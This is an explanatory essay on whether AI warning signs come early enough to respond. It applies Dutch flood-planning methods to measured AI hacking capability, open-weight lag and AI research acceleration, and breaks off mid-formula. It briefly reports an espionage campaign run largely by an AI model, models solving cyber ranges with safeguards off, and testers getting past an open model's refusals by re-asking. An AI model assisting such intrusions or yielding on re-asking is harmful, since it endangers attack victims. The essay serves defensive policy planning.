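# AI warning times and the time needed to respond

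## Why a warning can arrive too late to use

Governments, companies and researchers watch for signs that artificial intelligence (AI) is becoming able to do serious harm. A sign is useful only if people can act on it before the harm comes, and many possible responses, such as passing a law or negotiating a treaty, take years. With the European Union's AI Act, for example, the response took longer than the warning lasted. In June 2020 the American company OpenAI opened GPT-3, a language model that could write, translate and program on request, to outside developers. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by their intended purpose and had no rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within months a very large number of people were using a general-purpose model. Legislators added rules for such models to the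 Act, and the rules began to apply in August 2025. Counting from GPT-3, Europe had about two and a half years of warning and needed a little over five to respond.

No catastrophe occurred during the gap, and the dates are debatable. Counting from an earlier model, or from ChatGPT itself, would change the warning time and the response time by the same amount, so the shortfall would still be about 32 months.

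After any warning, people have to notice it, agree on what it means, choose a response, put it in place and wait for it to work. If that takes longer than the time remaining, they can be unprepared even for an event they predicted correctly. More accurate forecasts help little unless they also come earlier or someone finds a faster response. Some recent jumps in AI capability have come with months of notice or less, so comparing warning time with response time matters more for AI than for most subjects of long-range planning.

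### Planning backwards from the point of failure

Dutch water management has a useful term for this problem. An adaptation tipping point is the point at which conditions have changed so much that the current strategy can no longer meet its objectives. Studies of climate change usually start with climate scenarios and work forward to the damage. In *Using adaptation tipping points to prepare for climate change*, Kwadijk, Haasnoot and colleagues (2010) started instead with the existing Dutch strategies for flood defence, drinking water and the protection of Rotterdam's harbour, and asked how long each would keep working under different scenarios. They found that climate change seemed more likely to threaten the fresh water supply in the west of the country than to cause flooding there. Policymakers also found it useful to have the uncertainty expressed as the number of years the current strategy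 had left.

Gradual change can lead to an adaptation tipping point. The sea can rise a few millimetres a year until a dike no longer gives the protection the law requires. Similarly, an AI capability could improve smoothly and still pass the level that a safeguard's designers planned for.

Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, turned this into a planning method. Each policy gets a sell-by date, which falls earlier in some scenarios than in others, and planners work out in advance which other policies they could switch to when that date arrives. They draw the result like a metro map, with a line for each policy, a terminus where that policy stops meeting its objectives, and transfer stations to the alternatives. The dates can be approximate, and it is enough to know that a policy will last about 50 years, at least 40 and at most 60.

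The planner counts backwards from the tipping point. Suppose a policy will fail in 2060 and its replacement takes 25 years to prepare and build. Work must then start by 2035, and this latest starting date is called a decision node. If work starts in 2040 instead, nothing will meet the objective from 2060 to 2065. Each possible response has its own decision node, because some take longer than others and some can build on existing work. A warning that comes too late for a new barrier may therefore be early enough for an evacuation plan.

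Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on a simplified version of a real Dutch problem, and they cite an older warning from the planning literature that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method works. The backward count is subtraction and needs no proof, but knowing whether organisations act when they reach a decision node requires empirical evidence that the method does not provide.

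### What makes a good signpost

Counting backwards gives a deadline, and planners then have to find out how close it is. In *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018) worked out how to do this for the Delta Programme, the Dutch government's long-term plan for flood safety and fresh water. Planners track indicators called signposts, such as global mean sea level, to learn whether the plan must change. The next action should begin when a signpost reaches a set value, called a trigger.

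A weak signal suggests that a tipping point may be approaching, and a strong one that it probably is. For signposts with good statistics, the 2018 paper suggests calling a trend strong if it passes the usual 5 per cent significance test, moderate between 5 and 15 per cent, and weak between 15 and 25 per cent. A weak signal can justify research and preparation long before construction is justified. When the Delta Programme saw signs that the sea might rise faster than its scenarios assumed, it ordered more research and kept its building schedule unchanged for the time being.

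Haasnoot and colleagues judge a signpost by five criteria:

- Measurability: people can observe the signpost and can tell when it has reached its critical value.
- Timeliness: the signal comes early enough to prepare and carry out the next action.
- Reliability: false alarms and missed alarms are both improbable.
- Convincibility: the people who must act will believe the signal, because it fits what they already see, or because they trust whoever produced it and the way they did so.
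- Institutional connectivity: the signal fits the way the responsible organisations make decisions, and gives them something they can act on.

These criteria conflict, and timeliness tends to be the one sacrificed. Flood damage is a convincing signpost because preventing floods is the purpose of the policy and people can understand the damage without statistics. But it is a poor source of early warning. Extreme floods are rare, so a trend in them takes a long time to show, and the damage also depends on how much people have built in the flood's path. Sea level is nearer the start of the causal chain. It is less noisy and gives an earlier signal, but the audience must accept the reasoning that links millimetres at a tide gauge to a future disaster.

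A warning can also come late because the monitoring team waits for a signal at the 5 per cent significance level, which makes false alarms rare. The Delta Programme's analysts generated artificial weather records for a future with 4 °C of warming by 2100 and tested when a trend would become visible. For the yearly shortage of rain, half of the records gave a signal at that level only between about 2025 and 2035. For average summer river flow, the date was around 2035 to 2045. The trend was present in every record from the start, but the analysts needed years of data to tell it from ordinary variation.

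Whether a warning arrives too late depends on how long the response takes. A signal in 2035 is early enough for a measure that takes two years, but useless for one that needed a decision in 2030. A signpost can therefore be accurate, well measured and widely believed, and still not give enough time to respond. Haasnoot and colleagues conclude that if a response takes decades and being late would be very damaging, planners may have to act on a weak signal, and in some cases must act without waiting for one.

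The same trade-off applies to AI. Confirmed attacks in which criminals used an AI system to break into a power grid would convince almost any government, but the harm would already have begun. A test showing that a model can find the flaws needed for such an attack comes earlier but is much easier to dispute. A government that acts only on confirmed attacks will not have time for the slowest responses.

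### A barrier that takes thirty years

Faster change can shorten the time left to respond, as the Dutch storm surge barriers show. These movable gates shut when a storm drives the sea inland. They are expected to reach the end of their working lives in the second half of this century, according to the Delta Programme's newest plan, Deltaprogramma (2026). Flood defences on this scale can take 20 to 30 years to put in place. If sea-level rise accelerates, replacing the barriers becomes an issue ten years sooner with 2 °C of warming and twenty years sooner with 4 °C, according to the Delta Programme's *What is the situation regarding the rising sea level*.

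Suppose a flood barrier will need replacing in 2080 and the work takes 30 years (the figures are only illustrative). Officials must then decide on the replacement by 2050. If the sea rises faster and the barrier needs replacing by 2060, they must decide by 2030, because the work still takes 30 years. Seen from 2026, the time until the barrier needs replacing has shrunk by a little over a third, from 54 years to 34, while the time left to decide has shrunk from 24 years to four. Officials must also decide with twenty fewer years of measurements, for a structure that should last much longer than it takes to build.

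Another signpost is how often the barriers close. The Delta Programme tracks both closures and alarms for a possible closure, because alarms are more frequent and likely to show a trend sooner. Even so, by the time the gates were visibly closing more often, the date for ordering new ones could have passed.

### Two meanings of "lead time"

Writers on this subject often use the phrase "lead time", with two different meanings. Haasnoot and colleagues use it for the time needed to study, prepare and implement an action. Forecasters usually use it for the length of the warning. In *An integrated view on the uncertainties of sea-level rise*, Hermans, de Winter and colleagues (2025) use it for the interval between an early sign of instability in the climate system and the tipping point, and elsewhere in the paper they refer to the lead times of adaptation measures. A thirty-year lead time could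 therefore mean a long warning, which helps planners, or a slow response, which makes it harder to act in time. The phrase is best kept to quotations and reports of what a source says, with its meaning made clear.

Warning time runs from the first usable signal of a development to when existing arrangements fail. Response time runs from the same signal to when a response is working. It includes interpretation, decision, implementation and the delay before the measure takes effect, so it is normally longer than the planner's lead time, which leaves out much of the debate. Margin is warning time minus response time, and a negative margin means the response comes too late. For the AI Act and general-purpose models, the margin was about minus 32 months.

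Warning time depends on when an organisation gets a warning it can use. A result kept in a company's internal records gives a government no warning time, however clear it is to the engineers who produced it. Two organisations can therefore have very different warning times for the same development and date of failure.

### Where the comparison with AI is weaker

Sea level is a single quantity that tide gauges and satellites measure in millimetres, whereas AI capability has many dimensions. A model may be excellent at programming and mediocre at planning laboratory work, and no agreed formula converts one ability into the other, so people watching one dimension may miss a failure that comes through another. Dutch law also sets an unusually exact standard for each protected area, for instance that a critical water level should occur no more than once in 1,250 years, and a planner can calculate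 when a dike will fall short. AI policy has few objectives that precise. The date at which an AI safeguard "fails" is often a judgement, and people who agree on every measurement may still choose dates years apart.

Sea-level rise, like AI, is hard to predict. Hermans and colleagues, reporting on a workshop of 22 scientists and policymakers, expect large uncertainties about it to last for decades and think that a rapid acceleration will remain possible. The Dutch method was made for deep uncertainty, and access to measurements is a bigger obstacle to using it for AI. Public bodies measure the sea and publish what they find, but AI developers are the first to test their own models, often months before release, and have commercial reasons to withhold some of the results.

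The largest difference is that AI developers can respond to a policy in ways that change what its signpost measures. If a government announced that a certain test score would trigger regulation, a developer could train its model to score just below it, delay the test, or release the model early to get ahead of the rule. People respond to flood warnings and defences too, but without changing the height of the water. Businesses may stop investing in low-lying areas, and households may have less incentive to protect themselves once a government builds defences. Hermans and colleagues point out that earlier work on signposts, including the five criteria, gave little attention to such reactions. AI developers can also react by slowing down, which would lengthen the warning time, whereas the Netherlands cannot slow sea-level rise on its own.

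## How to calculate whether a response will be ready in time

A response will be ready in time if the warning lasts at least as long as the work that has to follow it. That work has four stages, which gives the condition

W ≥ D + A + I + E

The response time, R, is the sum of the times needed to interpret the signal (diagnosis, D), decide what to do (agreement, A), implement the decision (I) and have it take effect (E). The margin is the warning time, W, minus the response time, or W − R. Cryptographers use a similar comparison, Mosca's inequality, to judge when to replace an encryption method.

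Suppose a government learns that AI models are getting better at designing pathogens. Its scientists take three months to confirm the finding, ministers take six to choose a rule for companies that sell synthetic DNA, and officials take twelve to write and introduce it. The companies then need three months to get their screening working. R is therefore 24 months. If the danger is 20 months away, the margin is minus four months. Planners easily overlook E, the last three months in this example, because a rule can look finished on the day it comes into force.

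### Only the longest chain counts

Adding the four times gives the response time only if each stage has to wait for the one before. In practice, some tasks can be done at the same time, and the response time then depends on the critical path, which is the sequence of dependent steps that takes the most time.

Suppose two governments want to limit the computing power used to train AI, and each wants to check on the other. Lawyers need 18 months to draft a treaty. Engineers start at the same time on a monitoring device for data centres, which takes them 30 months to develop. Installing and testing the device takes another 12 months, so the arrangement is working after 42 months. If the lawyers take only nine months, the total is still 42 months, and the treaty is finished 21 months before the device is developed instead of 12. If the engineers save six months, the total falls to 36.

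Speeding up work on the device also helps only up to a point. If the engineers finish in 12 months, 18 fewer than planned, the total falls by only 12, to 30 months, because they must then wait for the lawyers. If the device still takes 30 months but the engineers cannot start until the treaty specifies what it must measure, the total is 18 + 30 + 12 = 60 months, and each extra month of drafting adds a month. The engineers could avoid most of that delay by starting on a guess, at the risk of building the wrong device.

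Work that depends on several parallel tasks also tends to start later than their averages suggest. If two tasks each have an even chance of taking 12 or 24 months, each takes 18 on average. But both finish in 12 months only a quarter of the time, so the average wait for both is 21 months.

### The probability of being late

Nobody knows W or R exactly before the event, so planners need the probability that the margin is negative. Comparing the average warning time with the average response time can hide this risk. Suppose the warning is equally likely to last 12, 24 or 36 months, and the response is equally likely to take 10, 18 or 32 months. The warning averages 24 months and the response 20, so the response is ready four months early on average. But it is late in three of the nine possible combinations: a 12-month warning with an 18-month or 32-month response, and a 24-month warning with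 a 32-month response. If the two times are independent, the response has a one in three chance of being late.

Warning time and response time may well not be independent. A dramatic demonstration of a new capability might leave little time to respond but also make people respond faster. An unfamiliar capability might go unnoticed until late and then take longer to interpret. If the shortest warning always came with the quickest response and the longest with the slowest, the response in this example would never be late. With another pairing of the same six numbers, it would be late two times in three.

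### Where to put the trigger

If a measured capability grows exponentially, planners can work out how early a trigger must come. In R months, a capability with a doubling time of d months grows by a factor of 2^(R/d). To leave R months for the response, work must therefore begin when the capability reaches

trigger level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(R/d)

If a response takes 24 months and the capability doubles every 8 months, the capability will double three times during the response, so the trigger has to be set at one eighth of the dangerous level. If the doubling time then falls to 4.7 months, the same three doublings take about 14 months, and the response is about ten months late. To keep 24 months of warning, planners would have to lower the trigger to about one thirty-fourth of the dangerous level.

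These doubling times are estimates by AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, from November 2025 and February 2026. They describe growth in the length of the hacking tasks that leading models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the danger begins when models can reliably complete tasks that take an expert 40 hours. The triggers would then be:

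| Response time | Trigger if the doubling time is 8 months | Trigger if the doubling time is 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 24 hours | 17 hours |
| 12 months | 14 hours | 7 hours |
| 24 months | 5 hours | 70 minutes |
| 60 months | 13 minutes | 21 seconds |

A fixed trigger gives a fixed number of doublings of warning, so the warning time in months depends on the doubling time. A trigger at one eighth leaves three doublings, so each month cut from the doubling time shortens the warning by three months. The trigger needed for a slow response is much more sensitive to the doubling time. For a five-year response, the faster growth moves the trigger from a 13-minute task to a 21-second one, which no government would treat as an alarm. Models passed both levels some time ago, so in this example a five-year response should already be under way.

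The doubling time also depends on which years the analyst includes. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus Research put it at 9.8 months counting from 2019 and 5.7 months counting from 2024. For a response that takes 24 months, the longer estimate puts the trigger at a little under a fifth of the dangerous level, and the shorter one puts it at about a nineteenth.

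### What can go wrong with the formula

The formula works only if planners know the dangerous level, growth is smooth, and the indicator measures what they are worried about. If the true dangerous level is half of what planners assumed, they lose one doubling time, which is 8 of the 24 months in the first example. If it is a quarter of what they assumed, they lose 16 months.

Growth is often less smooth than the fitted curve. AISI says its exponential fit is imperfect and not a fixed law, and two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did significantly better than the trend. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a larger jump. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing attacks. With their safeguards switched off, both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt.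 A trigger set at a 50 per cent success rate on this range would have given no advance notice, because no model that AISI reported on scored between 0 and 100 per cent. The underlying skill may have grown more gradually, since a pass-or-fail test does not measure partial progress.

Testing at intervals also delays detection. If evaluators examine a new frontier model every four months, a capability can pass the trigger almost four months before anyone sees it. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, most of a doubling can happen before the response begins.

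The indicator's validity depends on how closely the test resembles the danger it is meant to detect. An earlier AISI range simulated a small, weakly defended company network. Zero Energy has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. A government worried about well-defended networks could have set its trigger on the easier range and been warned of a different danger.

### Earlier triggers raise more false alarms

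A cautious planner might deal with this uncertainty by setting the trigger very low. But a lower trigger is more likely to be a false alarm, because progress has more chances to stall before it reaches the dangerous level. Suppose progress has a 10 per cent chance of stalling for good during each doubling. A trigger three doublings below the dangerous level would then be a false alarm 27 per cent of the time, and a trigger five doublings below it would be a false alarm 41 per cent of the time.

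Stephens, Bell and Lawrence (2018), in *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea-level rise*, met this problem when they designed triggers for the New Zealand coast. They wanted to prevent very high storm-tides, the water levels that tides and storms produce together, from becoming common. They set the threshold at five storm-tides in ten years at a height that now has a 1 per cent chance of occurring in any year. Waiting to count storm-tides that high would give no useful warning, so they counted lower ones. The trigger was five in ten years at a height that now has a 5 per cent yearly chance, and the early signal was five in ten years at a height that now has an 18 per cent yearly chance.

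Across six tide gauges and three sea-level scenarios, the median starting year of the ten-year period was 2030 for the early signal, 2043 for the trigger and 2054 for the threshold. Going by the medians, there would be 13 years for preparation and 11 for construction, but the dates varied so much that Stephens and colleagues gave the early signal an 80 per cent probability of coming before the threshold, and the trigger only 50 per cent. They found it hard to choose a trigger that would almost certainly come in time without the risk of it coming decades too soon. They suggest also watching social and economic signs, such as insurers withdrawing cover.

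The levels did not work well on other coasts either. In Zanzibar and at Cabo San Lucas in Mexico, where tides matter more than storm surges, the early signals designed for New Zealand were already occurring.

Planners can check for this difficulty before they adopt a trigger. Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans (2019), in *Assessing the capacity of adaptive policy pathways to adapt on time*, calculate two probabilities for every possible trigger value T, where S is the reading of the signpost:

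- False alarm: the probability that S is at or above T although conditions have not changed.
- Missed alarm: the probability that S is below T although the adaptation tipping point has arrived.

Raising the trigger T makes false alarms less common and missed alarms more common. Raso and colleagues plot both probabilities on one graph, which they call a trigger-probability mapping. If both are low over some range of values, the trigger belongs in that range. If there is no such range, the signpost is too noisy, and changing the trigger only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other.

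They tested the method on a plan to raise the Afsluitdijk, a 32-kilometre Dutch dam, if its expected failure rate reached once in 5,000 years. One candidate signpost, the average rate of sea-level rise over ten years, was very good at detecting a tipping point caused by a faster-rising sea but could hardly detect one caused by stronger storms. A 20-year average of each year's highest water level worked for both. When they weighted the errors by their costs, the cheapest trigger was between 2.3 and 2.6 metres, depending on which cause they assumed.

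The plan also allowed engineers to remove part of the dam's outer core and make room for nature if the failure rate fell to once in 12,000 years. No value of the same signpost kept both errors low for this decision. Adding records from four neighbouring gauges reduced the risk of error but did not eliminate it. Where better data are unavailable or too expensive, Raso and colleagues recommend redesigning the plan to include measures that do not depend on a signal.

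Averaging a signpost over a long period removes noise but also shortens the warning time. If a quantity rises steadily, its average over the past 20 years equals its value about ten years ago.

How many false alarms to accept depends on how much worse it is to miss a real danger than to act needlessly. If missing one is k times as bad, acting is the better choice whenever the probability of real danger is above 1/(1 + k). In an idealised example by Raso and colleagues, acting needlessly costs $1 million and failing to act when needed costs $2 million, so acting is better above a probability of one third. Contamin and Ellison (2009), in *Indicators of regime shifts in ecological systems*, count a late alarm as five times as bad as a premature one, which lowers the threshold to one sixth, though they call the factor of five arbitrary. Raso and colleagues regard the choice of trigger as partly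 political, because false alarms and late alarms often hurt different people.

### Signals that appear once the change has begun

Some signposts change so late that they are useful only if the response is very fast. Ecologists have studied this problem in regime shifts, which are large, abrupt and lasting changes in an ecosystem, such as the collapse of a fishery. In theory, an ecosystem near such a shift recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so measurements of it fluctuate more. A manager could watch for the extra variability without fully understanding its causes.

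In 2009, Reinette Biggs, Stephen Carpenter and William Brock tested whether this kind of warning would come early enough, using a computer model of a lake fishery that overfishing or the loss of shoreline habitat could push into collapse. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Turning back from the brink* (2010), large increases in the indicators appeared only once a shift had started. Managers could still prevent the collapse at that point if they could cut fishing quickly, but habitat restoration had to start well before the shift, so the indicators usually came too late for it. Carpenter explained in Devitt's *Can nature's leading indicators presage environmental disaster?* (2009) that fish shelter among trees that have fallen into the lake, and new trees take too long to grow.

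AI policy responses also differ in speed. A company can quickly withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Contamin and Ellison measured the difference by simulating phosphorus pollution that turns a clear lake murky. They restarted each simulation at different dates before the shift to see how early managers had to begin responding. In the slowest response, managers did nothing for ten years and then took fifty to cut the pollution by half. In the fastest, they acted at once and ended the pollution within two years.

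If the phosphorus came from a factory pipe, even the slowest response worked with 30 years of warning. If it came from farmland, the fastest response needed at least 35 years and the slowest at least 70, because the soil kept releasing phosphorus long after farmers stopped adding it. In the inequality, E was so large that speeding up the other three stages could not make up for it.

The farmland case was also harder to detect, because runoff varies a lot from year to year. The best indicators gave reasonably reliable warning about 5 years ahead for farmland and up to 40 years ahead for the factory. With the fastest response, the margin for farmland was at best minus 30 years. With the slowest response, the margin for the factory was up to plus 10 years.

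These are simulations, and the evidence from real lakes is mixed. For *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), researchers gradually added predatory fish to a lake over three years and compared it with a neighboring lake. Warning signs appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing, but the researchers were causing the change and knew where to look. A later study of lake records reached the conclusion in its title, *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*.

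Biggs and her colleagues recommend that researchers look for critical levels of an indicator, at which managers should act, and put less effort into detecting changes in it. Researchers can take the response time into account when they set such a level, but by the time a test detects a change, it may be too late for a slow response.

A late response can still be worth having. In Contamin and Ellison's simulations, lakes that had already turned murky recovered sooner if managers had started earlier. *The importance of transient social dynamics for restoring ecosystems* (2020) likewise describes a regime shift as a slope that people can manage and even reverse, and finds that slow policy can greatly lengthen a lake's recovery. Where damage is reversible, being two months late is much better than being two years late, so planners should estimate how late a response might be as well as how likely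 it is to be late.

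## How much warning AI developments give

The warning time for an AI capability can mean any of three intervals. The forecast clock runs from the day a trend first suggests that a capability is coming to the day some model has it. The misuse clock runs from the first demonstration of the capability to its first harmful use. The open-weight lag runs from the first closed frontier model with the capability, which outsiders can use only through its developer, to a comparable model that anyone can download.

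The interval that counts as the warning time depends on which safeguard is going to fail. If the safeguard is a company that monitors its users and bans hackers, it fails once an open-weight model can do the same work as the company's own, so the warning time is the open-weight lag. If a hospital's network is safe only because few criminals have the skill to break in, the misuse clock matters more. Work on a treaty that takes six years has to start from a forecast, because the other two intervals have so far been much shorter.

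### From a forecast to the capability

AISI estimated the doubling time for hacking at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. Both estimates are based on a set of self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then worked out the length of task that each model completes 80 per cent of the time, and fitted an exponential curve to the best models of each period. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, could do tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

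Suppose a government had wanted to forecast at that point when models would reliably do eight-hour tasks. Eight hours is 30 times as long as 16 minutes, or nearly five doublings. A doubling time of 8 months gives a date around the start of 2029, and 4.7 months gives about September 2027, so the revised estimate shortens the warning by 16 months. But in the spring of 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of more than eight hours on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so on five of the six. Six tasks are a small sample, and Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest model at hacking at the time, so a forecast based on a better one would have been somewhat less wrong. Even so, the capability seems to have arrived more than a year before even the earlier date.

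The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, and AISI calculated a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from software engineering tests by METR, a research non-profit. But a curve that closely fits past models can still predict the next one poorly.

The tests are also becoming too easy for the newest models. AISI's longest task takes an expert only 12 hours. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) so that it can compare old models with new ones. Without that limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, reports that the skills used in AI research are getting harder to measure too. If evaluators cannot build longer tasks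 quickly enough, forecasters will lack the data they need to extend the trend.

### A score near zero can rise within months

AI systems can go from a very low score on a test to a perfect one within months. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that a player must work out by exploring. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that when the test launched in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

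That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup Astra scored 70.3 per cent, so anyone who looked only at standard results would have underestimated what the model could do with suitable software around it. Either score is a very large rise from eight months earlier.

On the previous version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent in May 2025, and Astra reached 95.8 per cent a year and a half later. The newer test lasted about half as long, even though a score of under 1 per cent the following year might reasonably have led someone to expect it to last longer.

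For example, suppose winning a game takes 50 correct moves in a row. A model that gets each move right 90 per cent of the time wins about one game in 200. At 99 per cent it wins three games in five, and at 99.9 per cent it wins nineteen in twenty. Measuring accuracy per move therefore reveals progress earlier than counting wins, which remain rare until the model is quite reliable. AISI does something similar on its simulated networks by recording how many steps of an attack a model completes.

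Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a similar rise on the strategy video game Slay the Spire. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90 per cent of games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty the best model wins 20 per cent, against an estimated 85 per cent for top human players. The game is nearly ten years old and the models have a lot of knowledge about it, but they also did reasonably well on a sequel that came out this year. The score alone does not show whether the best models will stay at 20 per cent for months or for years.

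### From a demonstration to harmful use

Warning times for misuse are hard to measure because attackers seldom disclose what they have done, but one case gives a rough idea. In February 2024, Richard Fang and colleagues showed in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* that AI agents built on GPT-4 could break into test websites without human help. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations in which attackers had used its Claude model to do most of the work. The company blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group and, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), called the campaign the first documented large-scale attack to run without substantial human intervention.

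That makes 19 months, but both ends are uncertain. Somebody may have used AI in this way earlier without getting caught, which would make the true interval shorter. The websites Fang and colleagues used were also much easier targets than a well-run company, so counting from the first demonstration against realistic defences would shorten the interval too.

Sometimes there is no time between the warning and the incident. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) links to an OpenAI report on a breach of the company's own research infrastructure on 19 July 2026, during a round of hacking evaluations called ExploitGym. Anyone who waited for the test results before securing that infrastructure would have been too late.

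A developer can delay misuse of a model by controlling who may use it and monitoring what they do with it, but only while nobody can get the same capability elsewhere.

### From closed models to open ones

AISI calls the open-weight lag "a preparation time", because defenders who can use the best closed models have that long to act before others get similar capabilities without the safeguards. In July 2026 it put the lag in hacking at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months that it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two comparisons:

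- On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released 4 months before it.
- On a simulated company network, where an attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months before it.

AISI gives more weight to the short tasks because it has only a few simulated networks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance. The models' built-in refusals gave defenders hardly any extra time. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, occasionally declined a task, and the testers simply asked again. Cost did not hold the open models back either. A long run on a simulated network cost roughly $85 with the closed Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

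For AI in general, Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months from January to late May 2026. It compares models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

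AISI and Epoch AI measure the lag between closed and open-weight models by different rules, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Suppose a closed model appears in January, a better one replaces it at the frontier in April, and an open-weight model matches the January model in July. AISI counts from the January release and gets a lag of six months. Epoch AI counts from April, when the January model was replaced, and gets three months. If no better open-weight model comes out, Epoch AI's figure then grows by a day every day, and those days are included in its average. AISI's rule is more useful for defenders, because they can start preparing for the January model's abilities in January.

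Epoch AI is also generous about what counts as catching up. It resamples the benchmark scores to allow for uncertainty, and an open model needs to beat the closed one in only 5 per cent of the samples. Requiring a strictly higher score raises the lag from four months to six. Epoch AI says the true lag may be longer, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to public ones, and closed developers do not always release their best models.

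By June 2026 some people thought the lag had stopped mattering. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had just urged organisations to prepare for faster AI-assisted attacks. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) agreed with the agencies and argued that freely available models had closed the gap.

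Later measurements suggest that this was premature. In October the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart place it between GPT-5.4, a closed model from March that scored 157, and GPT-5.5, from April, which scored 162. Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165. AISI had cautioned in July that its estimate of 4 to 7 months did not predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and on this index they still had not after six months. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests, but a sudden advance at the frontier can apparently shorten the forecast clock and lengthen the open-weight lag at the same time, so a planner who watched only one of them would be misled.

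### Whether progress is speeding up

Faster AI progress shortens the time between forecasting a capability and its arrival, and it does so for every capability at once. The most detailed evidence that progress is speeding up comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and looked at internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

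The published part of the case uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate of improvement, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9 times. If the old trend put a capability 24 months away, there would be about 13 months of warning at 1.9 times the earlier rate, about 22 months at 1.1 times and about 8 months at 2.9 times.

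When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations: the figures for Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The mix of companies can also affect an industry-wide trend. Todd gives an example from revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined growth rate rose as Anthropic made up more of the total, even if neither company sped up. The best score in the world could accelerate in the same way when a company that improves faster takes the lead.

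METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Lorica also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders cannot check the rest, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

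By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, although AI has automated some parts of the work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon did better than the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

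Both findings could be true, since they concern different companies and different indices. Google's position may also have changed. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said in an interview reported by The News International on 29 November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. METR's evidence seems stronger than Google's because an outside team collected it, whereas Google assessed itself. But METR's evidence covers only one company and one year.

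Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would imply. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Capability depends on training compute as well as on better methods, so if methods alone are to double the overall pace, they must improve two to three times as fast as before. In a simple economic model, the rate at which researchers improve methods is proportional to

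√(research labour × computing power for experiments)

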